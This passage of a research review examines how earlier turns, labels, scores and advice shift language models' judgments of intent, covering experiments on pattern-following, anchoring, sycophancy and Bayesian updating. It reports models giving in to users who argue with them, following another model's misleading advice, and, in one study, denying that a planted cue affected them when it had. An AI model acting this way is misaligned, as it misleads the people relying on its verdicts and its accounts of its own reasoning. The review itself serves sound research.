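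One of the borderline comments was "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano called it inappropriate in all ten runs, so P("no" | x) was 1. After ten turns of mostly "no" answers, it called the comment appropriate in all ten runs, so P("no" | history, x) was 0. The score is 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible, which means the model shifted completely away from the most common answer in the history.

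Across all models, items and histories, the average score was slightly negative, at d = −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to −0.13), where d is the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Temkit also reports that the model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item, history and length.

Judgments moved more in cases where the model's answers already varied. Where its ten answers in a fresh context were fairly evenly split, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 where all ten agreed. Temkit's "ambiguous" label was a poor guide to this variation, since the model gave the same answer every time in 79% of the cases with that label. The length of the history made no measurable difference, with five turns moving judgments as far as fifty.

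The effect was weak in comment moderation, the task most relevant to hostile intent. In the first version, with eleven models, d was −0.24 for code, −0.13 for meals and −0.12 for comments. The figure for comments depended on the software that sorted replies into "yes" and "no"; an earlier version of it gave −0.07.

The software could not classify 7% of the replies, many of them hedged answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B. Unclassified replies were more common in a fresh context (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%), so leaving them out may distort the comparison. Temkit recalculated the overall effect under the two most extreme assumptions about the missing answers and got d = −0.025 and d = −0.32. The effect is negative across that range, but almost zero at −0.025.

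### Which way the judgments moved

Temkit describes the overall result as a shift towards the answers in the history. In the main text, negative scores count as conforming, and the scores after mostly-"no" histories count as a push towards "no". But by the formula, a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means fewer "no" answers. The June version contains both readings, because an appendix correctly describes the result for the "dumbest idea" comment as a move away from the history.

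Other results in the paper agree with the formula. In the first version, Temkit found that the probability GPT-4.1 Nano gave to "yes" on the code items averaged 0.13 in a fresh context and rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. If Nano already answered "no" about 87% of the time, the share of "no" answers could rise by only about 0.13. Its average score on the same items after balanced histories was −0.30, a change too large to be a rise in "no" answers, so "no" must have become less common.

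Temkit's regression for the June version gives separate estimates for each history on the items labelled ambiguous:

| History | Bias score | Meaning by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.21 | "Yes" became more likely |
| Balanced | −0.16 | "Yes" became more likely |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.04 | "Yes" became slightly more likely |

If the formula is right, all three histories made the models more approving, and a run of rejections had the largest effect. A model that followed the pattern would have become less approving after the rejections. The overall d of −0.17 would then also be a poor summary, because it averages scores that count "no" with scores that count "yes", so a general move towards "yes" partly cancels out.

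The data on chutapp's *AMEL* code page include the verdict from every call, so a recount could settle the question. For now, we can safely conclude that earlier judgments in the context changed later ones, but AMEL is not good evidence that they made later judgments more like the earlier ones.

#### What in the history mattered

Temkit also tested whether the position of the skewed turns matters. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after fifty turns, of which 45 were balanced and five were mostly "no". The five came at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, about the same as when all fifty turns were mostly "no" (−0.39). Temkit concludes that any five skewed turns are enough to produce the effect.

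But another result in the June version undermines that conclusion. On the same code items, fifty balanced turns gave scores of −0.30 in Nano and −0.45 in Llama, an average of about −0.38, so the five skewed turns seem to have added nothing, wherever they were placed. When Temkit replaced the balanced judgments with fifty factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the scores shrank to −0.05 in Nano and −0.18 in Llama. In these two models, the presence of earlier judgments apparently mattered much more than their direction.

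Mostly-"no" histories moved judgments 1.52 times as far as mostly-"yes" ones. Temkit tested whether the word "no" or the idea of rejection was responsible by changing the question to "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. Mostly-"no" histories should still have had the larger effect if the word was responsible, and mostly-"yes" histories should have had it if rejection was. The ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12 in Nano and from 1.11 to 0.98 in Llama. With only 21 items, none of these ratios was reliably different from 1, so the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

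Qwen3 4B also stood out, with a reliably positive average score (d = 0.19). Temkit calls it contrarian, but that label is doubtful under the formula, because a positive average means the model either followed the histories or tended to answer "no" more often whatever they contained. The larger Qwen3 30B leaned the same way, but the statistical reliability of its result depended on which of two duplicate sets of answers Temkit kept.

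### Earlier verdicts and earlier cases

A run of rejections could make a model more approving because the history includes the rejected items as well as the verdicts. After nine pieces of dangerous code, a mediocre one may look good. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a contrast effect of this kind in a similar task, where models rated how relevant documents were to a search, several at a time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 generally gave later documents lower scores when the earlier ones were highly relevant.

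To separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the items, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other fixed. Yao, Chen and colleagues did this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), using refund, warranty and insurance requests under the policies of nine companies and agencies. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes.

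Before each decision, the model received three past cases that were near-copies of the request. In some sets the past claims were strong, such as a winter stay with no hot water at all. In others they were weak, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The researchers labelled all three cases APPROVE, labelled all three DENY, or left the decision out. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests. With them, it approved these shares:

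| Decision recorded on the past cases | Weak past claims | Strong past claims |
|---|---|---|
| DENY | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| None | 58.5% | 34.6% |
| APPROVE | 76.7% | 40.0% |

The new decision tended to match the recorded ones. Changing those from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 33.6 percentage points next to strong claims and by 44.6 next to weak ones, an average of 39.1. The facts alone had the opposite effect, as DeepSeek approved about 24 points fewer requests next to strong claims than next to weak ones when no decisions were recorded.

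When the labels are accurate, as they were in AMEL, the two effects work against each other. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests after strong claims marked APPROVE and 32.1% after weak claims marked DENY. The verdicts had the larger effect, but the net difference was only about eight points.

The balance is different in other recent models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna moved 11 to 36 points toward the labels, depending on the model and the set of past cases. Yao and colleagues detected no average label effect in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Sol moved about eight points away from the labels with one set of cases and showed no clear effect with the other. Opus's approval of individual requests still changed. With one set of cases, APPROVE labels raised its approval of 11 requests and lowered it for 20. The facts of the past cases, unlike the labels, shifted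 approval in the same direction in all six Claude and GPT models. Strong past claims without labels reduced approval by 13 to 41 points compared with weak ones.

If a model ignores the labels but reacts to the facts, a run of correctly rejected items should make the next borderline item more likely to pass, which is the direction AMEL's formula gives for mostly-"no" histories. But contrast doesn't fully explain the results, because AMEL's mostly-"yes" histories also made "yes" slightly more likely, when contrast should have made it less likely. The two experiments also differed in how closely the earlier items resembled the request. They were near-copies of it in Yao and colleagues' main test, while in AMEL they only belonged to the same task. The labels had a much smaller effect on DeepSeek when the past cases were near-copies of a different request. Still, reversing the stored decisions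 moved DeepSeek by 15.6 points when a search tool chose the past cases from a store with no near-copies of the request.

Neither experiment concerns hostility, but the distinction also applies to content moderation. Suppose a model has labelled nineteen violent threats as threats and now has to judge "I know where you park." Its earlier labels may make it more likely to answer "threat" again, but this message may also look mild compared with the ones before it. The view that models follow patterns explains only the effect of the labels.

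### Earlier scores for the same item

An earlier verdict may also concern the same item that the model is judging. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Their estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65.

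*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in eight models that graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. All the texts were moderately good or better. In one condition, the model received only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also received a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

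Seven of the eight models gave lower scores after the note. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

If the models had anchored on the number as people do, an earlier score of 1.0 should have lowered the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. The average score was 5.00 without the note, 4.80 when the note mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 with the full note, whatever the earlier score was. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1 gave somewhat higher scores when the earlier ones were higher. The common element in these results may be that the model was told someone had already failed the text. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing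 scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high earlier score would have raised the new one.

They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. These labels are close to moderation decisions, but they don't measure attributed intent. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it classified the messages from scratch, and 11.3% when the note included the wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers put a wrong label in the note, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without the note, 17 changed to the wrong label in the note.

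This is clearer evidence than AMEL that an earlier verdict can make a matching later verdict more likely. But a previous decision about the same message would normally deserve some weight, so the effect may reflect more than a habit of repetition.

### Habits over a whole conversation

In AMEL and in the two experiments with recorded decisions or scores, the researchers wrote the earlier verdicts into the context. Other researchers have let models produce their own history. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked whether a model that refuses, makes something up or gives in to a user's suggestion in one turn is more likely to do the same in the next. They measured this with a simple sum. For refusal, it is

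P(refuses | refused last turn) + P(answers | answered last turn)

One measure of persistence adds the probability that a model refuses after a refusal to the probability that it answers after an answer. If the previous turn makes no difference, the model refuses with some probability p either way, and the sum is p + (1 − p) = 1. A sum above 1 means that the behaviour persists. Three open-weight models averaged 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of harmful or sensitive requests. On the first set, they refused 90% of the time after a refusal and about 33% of the time after an answer. The sums were lower for giving in to the user (1.14 and 1.33) and for false answers to factual questions (1.12 and 1.13).

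These figures overstate the effect of history, because the researchers had sorted the questions so that similar ones followed each other. A dangerous request usually came after another dangerous request, and a model with no access to the earlier conversation would often refuse both. To control for this, Simhi and colleagues ran a further test on Llama-3.1-8B in which they kept the question fixed and varied the model's behavior in the previous turn. Some persistence remained, but much less, with sums between 1.03 and 1.20. The two sums for refusal were 1.17 and 1.05.

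Persistence also weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that each turn changed the subject. They conclude that changing the topic weakens the influence of earlier turns. Another possible explanation is that shuffling stopped similar questions from following each other. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect a quarrel about football to strongly affect how a model reads an unrelated message about a parking space.

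Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied models acting as agents that work step by step through mazes, web shops and games. They attribute the models' tendency to repeat earlier patterns to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation of the next one. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusual weight to tokens around the tenth place in its earlier replies. The researchers call this conversational inertia. As the conversation got longer, the weight on the model's own earlier replies grew, while the weight on the user's messages stayed about the same.

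Clearing most of the history at regular intervals improved performance. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 64.6 to 71.1. Replacing the deleted turns with a summary gave Qwen3-8B about the same score (68.8), so for that model the benefit seems to have come mainly from removing the old replies.

This is the most direct evidence of a copying mechanism. But the experiment shows an agent repeating an action, such as walking into the same wall, and doesn't show that a model would repeat a verdict about someone's intentions. Inertia also grew with length, while the shift in AMEL did not, so the two probably have different causes.

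### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can look like pattern-following, but it requires the user to express an opinion the model can agree with. In AMEL the user only asked questions, so a model that repeats "inappropriate" may be copying its own earlier answers, but it isn't being sycophantic. If the user had added "these people are all out to get me" to each question, either sycophancy or pattern-following could explain a run of hostile verdicts.

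In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The models almost always kept their original choice when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked them to reconsider. When the user argued for the rejected answer, the models switched to it 49% of the time. Claims that experts disagreed were especially effective.

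Even here, the models were not simply agreeing with the user. In a second version, the researchers chose the user's answer without regard to the model's first choice, so the user sometimes backed the answer the model had already picked. The models changed their choice 19.4% of the time, but overall they moved no closer to the user's side than they did after a neutral request. Being challenged seems to have made the models less sure of their first choice, whichever answer the user supported.

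Sycophancy could therefore affect how a model judges intent even when there is no run of earlier verdicts to copy. A single message from a suspicious user could push the model towards hostile readings, and one from a trusting user could push it away from them.

### Reducing the influence of earlier verdicts

The surest remedy is to judge each item in a fresh context, so that no earlier verdicts can influence the model. Temkit recommends this for decisions where a mistake would be serious and for items where the model's probabilities show uncertainty. It costs more than judging many items in one conversation.

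When separate contexts are impractical, Temkit suggests mixing items that probably deserve "yes" with items that probably deserve "no". The evidence that this helps is poor. Three models judged all 21 items for each question in a single conversation, so their own answers formed the history. When the probable "yes" items came first and the probable "no" items last, the share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 to 1.0. Interleaved items produced no such trend. But the answers would have followed the order of the items even if the history had no influence, as the June version acknowledges. Interleaving also left a larger average difference from the fresh-context answers (−0.116, compared with −0.015), and balanced histories shifted judgments considerably in the main experiment.

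Telling the model to disregard earlier decisions helps in some tasks. In DeepSeek, a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, while a plain instruction not to rely on them reduced it only to 29.1. On the compliance messages, a warning removed GPT-4.1's average loss of accuracy. But when GPT-4.1 graded a summary, the same warning barely changed the drop in score (0.46 points, compared with 0.43 before), and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it to 0.63. On a set of invented policies, though, step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek's label effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

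A fresh context also removes information the model may need, such as an earlier threat from the person who wrote "I know where you park."

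## The view that using earlier conversation is sound inference

According to the third view, a model usually judges intent worse without the earlier conversation, because a single message rarely shows what its writer meant. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) describes how people can spread a harmful aim over several turns that each look innocent.

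On this view, when earlier conversation shifts a model's judgment of intent, the shift is an error only if the conversation doesn't justify it. To tell whether a shift is justified, we need to know how large it should have been.

### How far a judgment should move

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of a warranted update. It is simplest with odds. A 10% chance that a message is hostile means odds of 1:9, or one hostile message for every nine harmless ones. The rule is

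odds after the context = odds before the context × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the context would be if the message were hostile than if it were harmless.

Suppose that "I know where you park" has a 10% chance of being hostile on its own, that the same sender made threats earlier in the conversation, and that such threats are four times as likely from a sender with hostile intent as from one without it. (These numbers are invented too.) The odds of hostility rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The warranted update is therefore about 21 percentage points. If the threats came from someone with no connection to the sender, they would be equally likely whether or not the sender was hostile, so the probability should stay at 10%.

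A model can make the mistake of letting uninformative context raise the probability it assigns to hostile intent, for example from 10% to 25% after a stranger's threats. It can also raise that probability too far in response to informative context, for example from 10% to 60% after the sender's own threats. Either error would look like hostile attribution bias, but in the second case some increase was justified.

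How far a model should update also depends on the starting probability. The same earlier threats should raise the probability that a message is hostile from 1% to about 4%, or from 50% to 80%. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a probability of 10% to 64%, but a second message that merely quotes the first threat adds almost nothing. A model that treated ten repetitions of one threat as ten separate pieces of evidence would become practically certain of hostility.

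### Whether models update in this way

A theoretical result from Xie and colleagues (2022) gives a reason to expect something like Bayesian updating from language models. They showed that an ideal predictor trained on a certain kind of artificial text would implicitly perform Bayesian inference when it used the examples in its prompt. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof needs specific assumptions about the training text and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models update well.

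Language models combine a base rate with new evidence approximately correctly when a problem states all the numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models scenarios with a base rate and the accuracy of a test. In one version, the base rate was 10%, and the test detected 90% of true cases but also flagged 10% of the others. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so the right answer is 50%. The models' direct answers to such problems were close to correct.

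The models did worse in a small follow-up that put the figures into a story. GPT-4o-mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. Each model was tested on only four problems, and both are well behind current models. Conversations are harder still, because nobody states how much more likely a hostile sender is to make a threat than another sender. Greater capability does seem to help, as *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem.

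*Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) gives an example closer to moderation. A model asked to identify a tweet's stance on abortion treated the tweet as ambiguous or rhetorical when it had no history. It could identify the stance once the context included the author's earlier messages, which repeatedly used pro-choice language. On this view, models should use history this way. However, the example concerns stance rather than intent, and the researchers chose it to show a case where history helped.

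### Weighing a speaker's motives

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed comparison of models with a rational standard. They studied whether models take account of a speaker's motives, which they call motivational vigilance. For instance, a salesperson's praise for a product should count for less than a friend's.

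Their first experiment used a game for two players. Each player estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained, and the second player had harder images with the same answers. The second player then either received a number from the first as advice or secretly looked at the first player's answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both parts. Like people in an earlier version of the game, the models moved their estimates less towards the number when it was advice. They also moved them less when the players were competing than when they shared the reward. Both adjustments make sense, because a rival has a reason to give misleading advice.

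When the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying. Wu and colleagues interpret this as too much trust. It may not be, because a player with a worse first guess should move further, and the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

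#### Friends, strangers and commissions

In the second experiment, a speaker recommended a financial, property or medical option, and the model judged how good the option was. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener, from a stranger to a romantic partner, and in how much they stood to gain from the recommendation. Combining four relationships with four incentives gave 16 speakers.

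Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with a mathematical model of a rational listener. It assumes that a speaker cares about

λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's own gain)

where λ is 1 for a completely altruistic speaker and 0 for a completely selfish one. The rational listener works backwards from the recommendation to the likely quality of the option. If a selfish speaker earns a large commission, that speaker would recommend the option whether it was good or bad. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the recommendation should hardly change the listener's opinion.

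The researchers asked each language model how trustworthy the speakers were and how attractive the incentives were. They put those ratings into the rational model and checked how well its predictions correlated with the language model's judgments of the options. They also compared those judgments with people's. These are some of the average correlations:

| Model | With the rational model | With people |
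|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The first four models did well, and matched people even more closely than they matched the rational listener. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational listener was 0.79 when the model itself received the recommendation, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

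These correlations don't rule out either of the ways a hostile bias could arise. A correlation shows whether a language model ranks and spaces the speakers sensibly, but not whether it adjusts its interpretation by the right amount. If it reacted twice as strongly as it should to every speaker, the correlation would stay the same. The rational model also starts from the language model's own ratings of trust, so any unwarranted belief about people's intentions would already be in λ. A language model that considered every stranger selfish could therefore still match the rational model perfectly.

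#### Real advertisements

The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with product names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel benefited from the deal. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 figures, but the highest was still only 0.31. Longer transcripts still gave worse results. When GPT-4o answered directly for itself, its correlation fell from 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts to zero for the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the other details in a long advertisement distract the models from the speaker's motives.

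The drop may have other causes. A real advertisement describes the product, and a good judge of quality should use that description, but the rational model leaves it out. The procedure also changed. In the second experiment, the language model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, so it could compare each speaker with those it had already rated. In the third, it rated each advertisement in a fresh context. Some of the consistency in the second experiment may therefore have come from having earlier ratings in context, which would support this view.

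#### Newer models and bad advice

The models in those experiments are now old, but Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a related weakness in six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model gave them suggestions at each step. Their success rate rose by 20 percentage points on average when the advice was good, and fell by 41 points when the other model tried to mislead them.

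Yet the models could distinguish helpful suggestions from misleading ones when the researchers asked, even though they didn't use this information when they acted. On a scale from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), they rated the misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and the helpful ones 0.54.

Robinson and colleagues then added software that does the updating explicitly. It starts with a 50% probability that the adviser is well-meaning, and asks the model to rate each suggested action without showing it the adviser's argument. If v is that rating, the software assumes a well-meaning adviser would make the suggestion with probability (1 + v)/2 and a malicious one with probability (1 − v)/2. A rating of −0.5 gives 0.25 and 0.75, which would change the odds that the adviser is well-meaning from 1:1 to 1:3, or a probability of 25%. The software moves only part of the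 way there, from 50% to about 44%, so it takes several bad suggestions to lower the estimate substantially.

This remedy recovered 36 of the points lost to misleading advice, compared with 18 for a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. With both remedies, the models also made less use of good advice, and their success rate with a helpful adviser fell by 17 and 16 points respectively.

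These experiments measure whether a model acts on advice, and a model can follow bad advice without judging the adviser to be kind. But the models often followed suggestions that they could identify as bad, so they were too trusting, which is the opposite of hostile attribution bias.

### When an apparent bias is reasonable

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case for this view in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, a manuscript on PhilArchive. He argues that researchers have been too quick to find human-like biases in language models. On his account, a response is biased only if it violates a genuine standard of good judgment, so a response that would be reasonable from a person with the same information isn't biased when a model gives it. He calls his approach "vindicatory" because philosophers and psychologists have defended human judgment in the same way.

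One of his examples is a famous logic puzzle. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the task is to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Logically, one should turn over the ace and the seven, because only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule. Most people don't do this, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which often chose the two. But if the task is interpreted as learning whether aces and twos tend to go together, and both are rare, turning over the ace and the two is the best choice.

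In a second example, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of pairs of drugs into five categories, and 85% of the pairs in the dataset belonged to the category for no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20% of the time. With the full training set, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time. Thorstad replies that someone who knows only that most pairs of drugs don't interact should guess that a given pair doesn't either, which would mean that GPT-3 didn't choose "no interaction" often enough.

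The third example is the most like a conversation. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt put flawed code in front of a programming problem. The models' solutions became less accurate and often included parts of the flawed code, which the researchers considered a form of anchoring. Thorstad argues that anchoring is a bias only if someone gives information more weight than it deserves as evidence. A house's listing price, for example, affects what buyers will pay, but it is also evidence about the house. The flawed code was relevant in the same way, since it resembled a solution and could contain correct lines. Even if the code had been irrelevant, it would have been reasonable to presume it was relevant, because the models had learned mostly from prompts whose writers were not trying to mislead them.

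The presumption matters when judging hostile intent. People rarely put a stranger's threats before a message and then ask what the message means. If the input doesn't show who wrote the threats, a model might reasonably assign equal probability to the sender and to someone unrelated. The right probability of hostility is then about 20%, halfway between the 31% that applies if the sender wrote them and the 10% that applies if someone unrelated did. An experimenter who knows that a stranger wrote the threats would consider the ten-point increase unjustified, but the model's estimate would be the best one available from its input.

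However, the argument shows only that some reliance on context is reasonable. Thorstad points out that Jones and Steinhardt didn't show that the models relied too much on the flawed code, but nobody has shown that they relied on it the right amount either. The presumption is also weaker in moderation and security work, where some people write messages to mislead the system. Thorstad doesn't excuse every apparent bias, either. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the argument, he accepted that models' choices change when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths, and he called these framing effects undesirable.

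### When the context carries no information

The presumption of relevance no longer applies when the prompt makes clear that the earlier material is irrelevant. Jhang tested this by giving models a number before a factual question and telling them that it came from a random-number generator. There was a high number, 1.5 times the true answer, and a low one, the true answer divided by 1.5. The effect is

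anchoring index = [ln(answer after high number) − ln(answer after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

If the true answer is 90, the numbers are 135 and 60. A model that answers 90 both times has an index of 0, and one that repeats the numbers has an index of 1. Answers of 100 and 80 give about 0.28.

Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, so it followed random numbers almost completely. The average indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were small, which may support the view for strong models or may only show that they knew the answers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. An ambiguous message is more like an invented quantity, since the model has no stored answer to what the sender meant.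 Using the number may have been reasonable when the model had nothing else to go on. The researchers say that separating bias from a rational use of the number would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge.

Another of Jhang's experiments avoids this problem, because it used everyday decisions with no answer for the models to remember. The models gave the probability that one of two options was better for a person. Some prompts labelled an option as the current arrangement or the default, and stated that the label was random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option. The random labels often had little effect, while the advice had a large one. The view predicts this, though it is easier to recognise that a label is irrelevant when the prompt states it.

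In other experiments, models changed their answers in response to context that no sensible reader would count as evidence. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that an unrelated sentence about computers can lower a model's support for "Berlin" as the answer to a question about Germany. Information from that sentence reaches the point where the model calculates its answer, alongside information pointing to Berlin. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that, in most settings, models answered "yes" less often to yes/no questions about an image when given text unrelated to it. The effect was usually larger when the prompt presented the text as possibly related. Treating the text as relevant may explain the extra change, but answers also shifted without that suggestion. Not every model reacts this way, and most of the safety judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026)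 performed about as well with irrelevant context as without it.

It can be hard to tell whether context is uninformative. For example, Temkit found that verdicts on other items changed the next verdict, but a run of bad items might be weak evidence that the next one from the same source is bad too.

That defence is weaker for an experiment by Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. Part of it used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, without the option to answer "unknown", so models had to choose between two people, such as an older and a younger one. The researchers added short cues in favour of one group. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 18 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when the test was repeated without a cue. In an extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one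 age group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

Such a sentence contains no evidence about the people in the question. The model may have taken it as an instruction, which could be a reasonable way to treat a user's request but is not an inference about the people. Sound inference therefore can't fully explain how context changes models' judgments. Some changes don't fit compliance either. About one in ten of the reliable effects on BBQ went against the cue. Distrusting a cue would justify ignoring it, but would hardly justify favouring the other group.

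Blandfort and colleagues also asked the models, for a sample of answers, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had reliably pushed choices the wrong way, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference. So asking a model whether earlier conversation affected its verdict is a poor way to find out.

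## The view that models' fixed judgments outweigh context

In many of the experiments so far, models changed their judgments too readily. According to the fourth view, the greater problem is that models keep a reading learned in training when the context should change it. Suppose a colleague writes that he has a parcel for you and then adds, "I know where you park." The first message makes a threat very unlikely. A model with a fixed judgment might still label the second one a threat, because similar lines were usually threats in its training text.

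Such a model would seem hostile regardless of the earlier conversation. It would be more like a child with the lasting hostile schemas Dodge described than a student who has just been provoked. But a fixed judgment can also be too generous, as when a model keeps answering "harmless" after the sender has made open threats.

If this view is right, context should change models' judgments less than it warrants, in both directions. A small change alone is not enough to support the view, because the context may carry little information or the model may already have the right answer. The most useful experiments add information that changes the correct verdict or shows that the model's first verdict was wrong.

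Ambiguous statements can show a model's default reading because they contain too little evidence to settle the meaning. In *Introducing RoséBench*, Kucharski gave models 70 statements about roses and 30 about rosé wine, all using the word "rose", and asked how many were about wine. Some models counted too many and others too few. With a second, more ambiguous set, the estimates also changed with the order of the statements, so context can matter even when a model has a default reading. However, the statements aren't about intent, and some of the differences may be counting errors.

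### Notes about unfamiliar words

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 language models as judges, which label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were built for safety work. Their labels are indirect evidence of how models judge intent, since a request can be unsafe even if the user means no harm.

For one experiment, annotators wrote 194 requests around slang and events from after July 2024, near the end of many of the judges' training data. They labelled 61 requests unsafe and 133 safe, and added a short note explaining each new term. For example, "learn Chinese" is an insult for athletes who play badly, implying that their next job will be in China. The requests were supposed to be impossible to judge without this knowledge.

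The researchers measured how often the notes changed a judge's verdict:

context-sensitivity = verdicts that change when the note is added / all verdicts

They also used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of requests labelled unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe requests that the judge catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a judge labels 50 requests unsafe and is right about 36 of them, its precision is 36/50, its recall is 36/61 and its F1 score is 0.65. Catching five more unsafe requests without new false alarms would raise the score to 0.71.

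The notes raised F1 by about the same amount, 0.06 on average. GPT-OSS-20b gained 0.09, while Qwen3's score fell slightly. On another 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, notes about regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges had already learned the terms. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words.

This shows that judges use new information most when they have little to go on, as they should. Even very low sensitivity to context need not be a fault, because the notes never changed the correct label. For example, no judge changed its verdict on a request asking why everyone online was posting "learn Chinese". The question seems innocent with or without the note, so there was probably nothing to correct.

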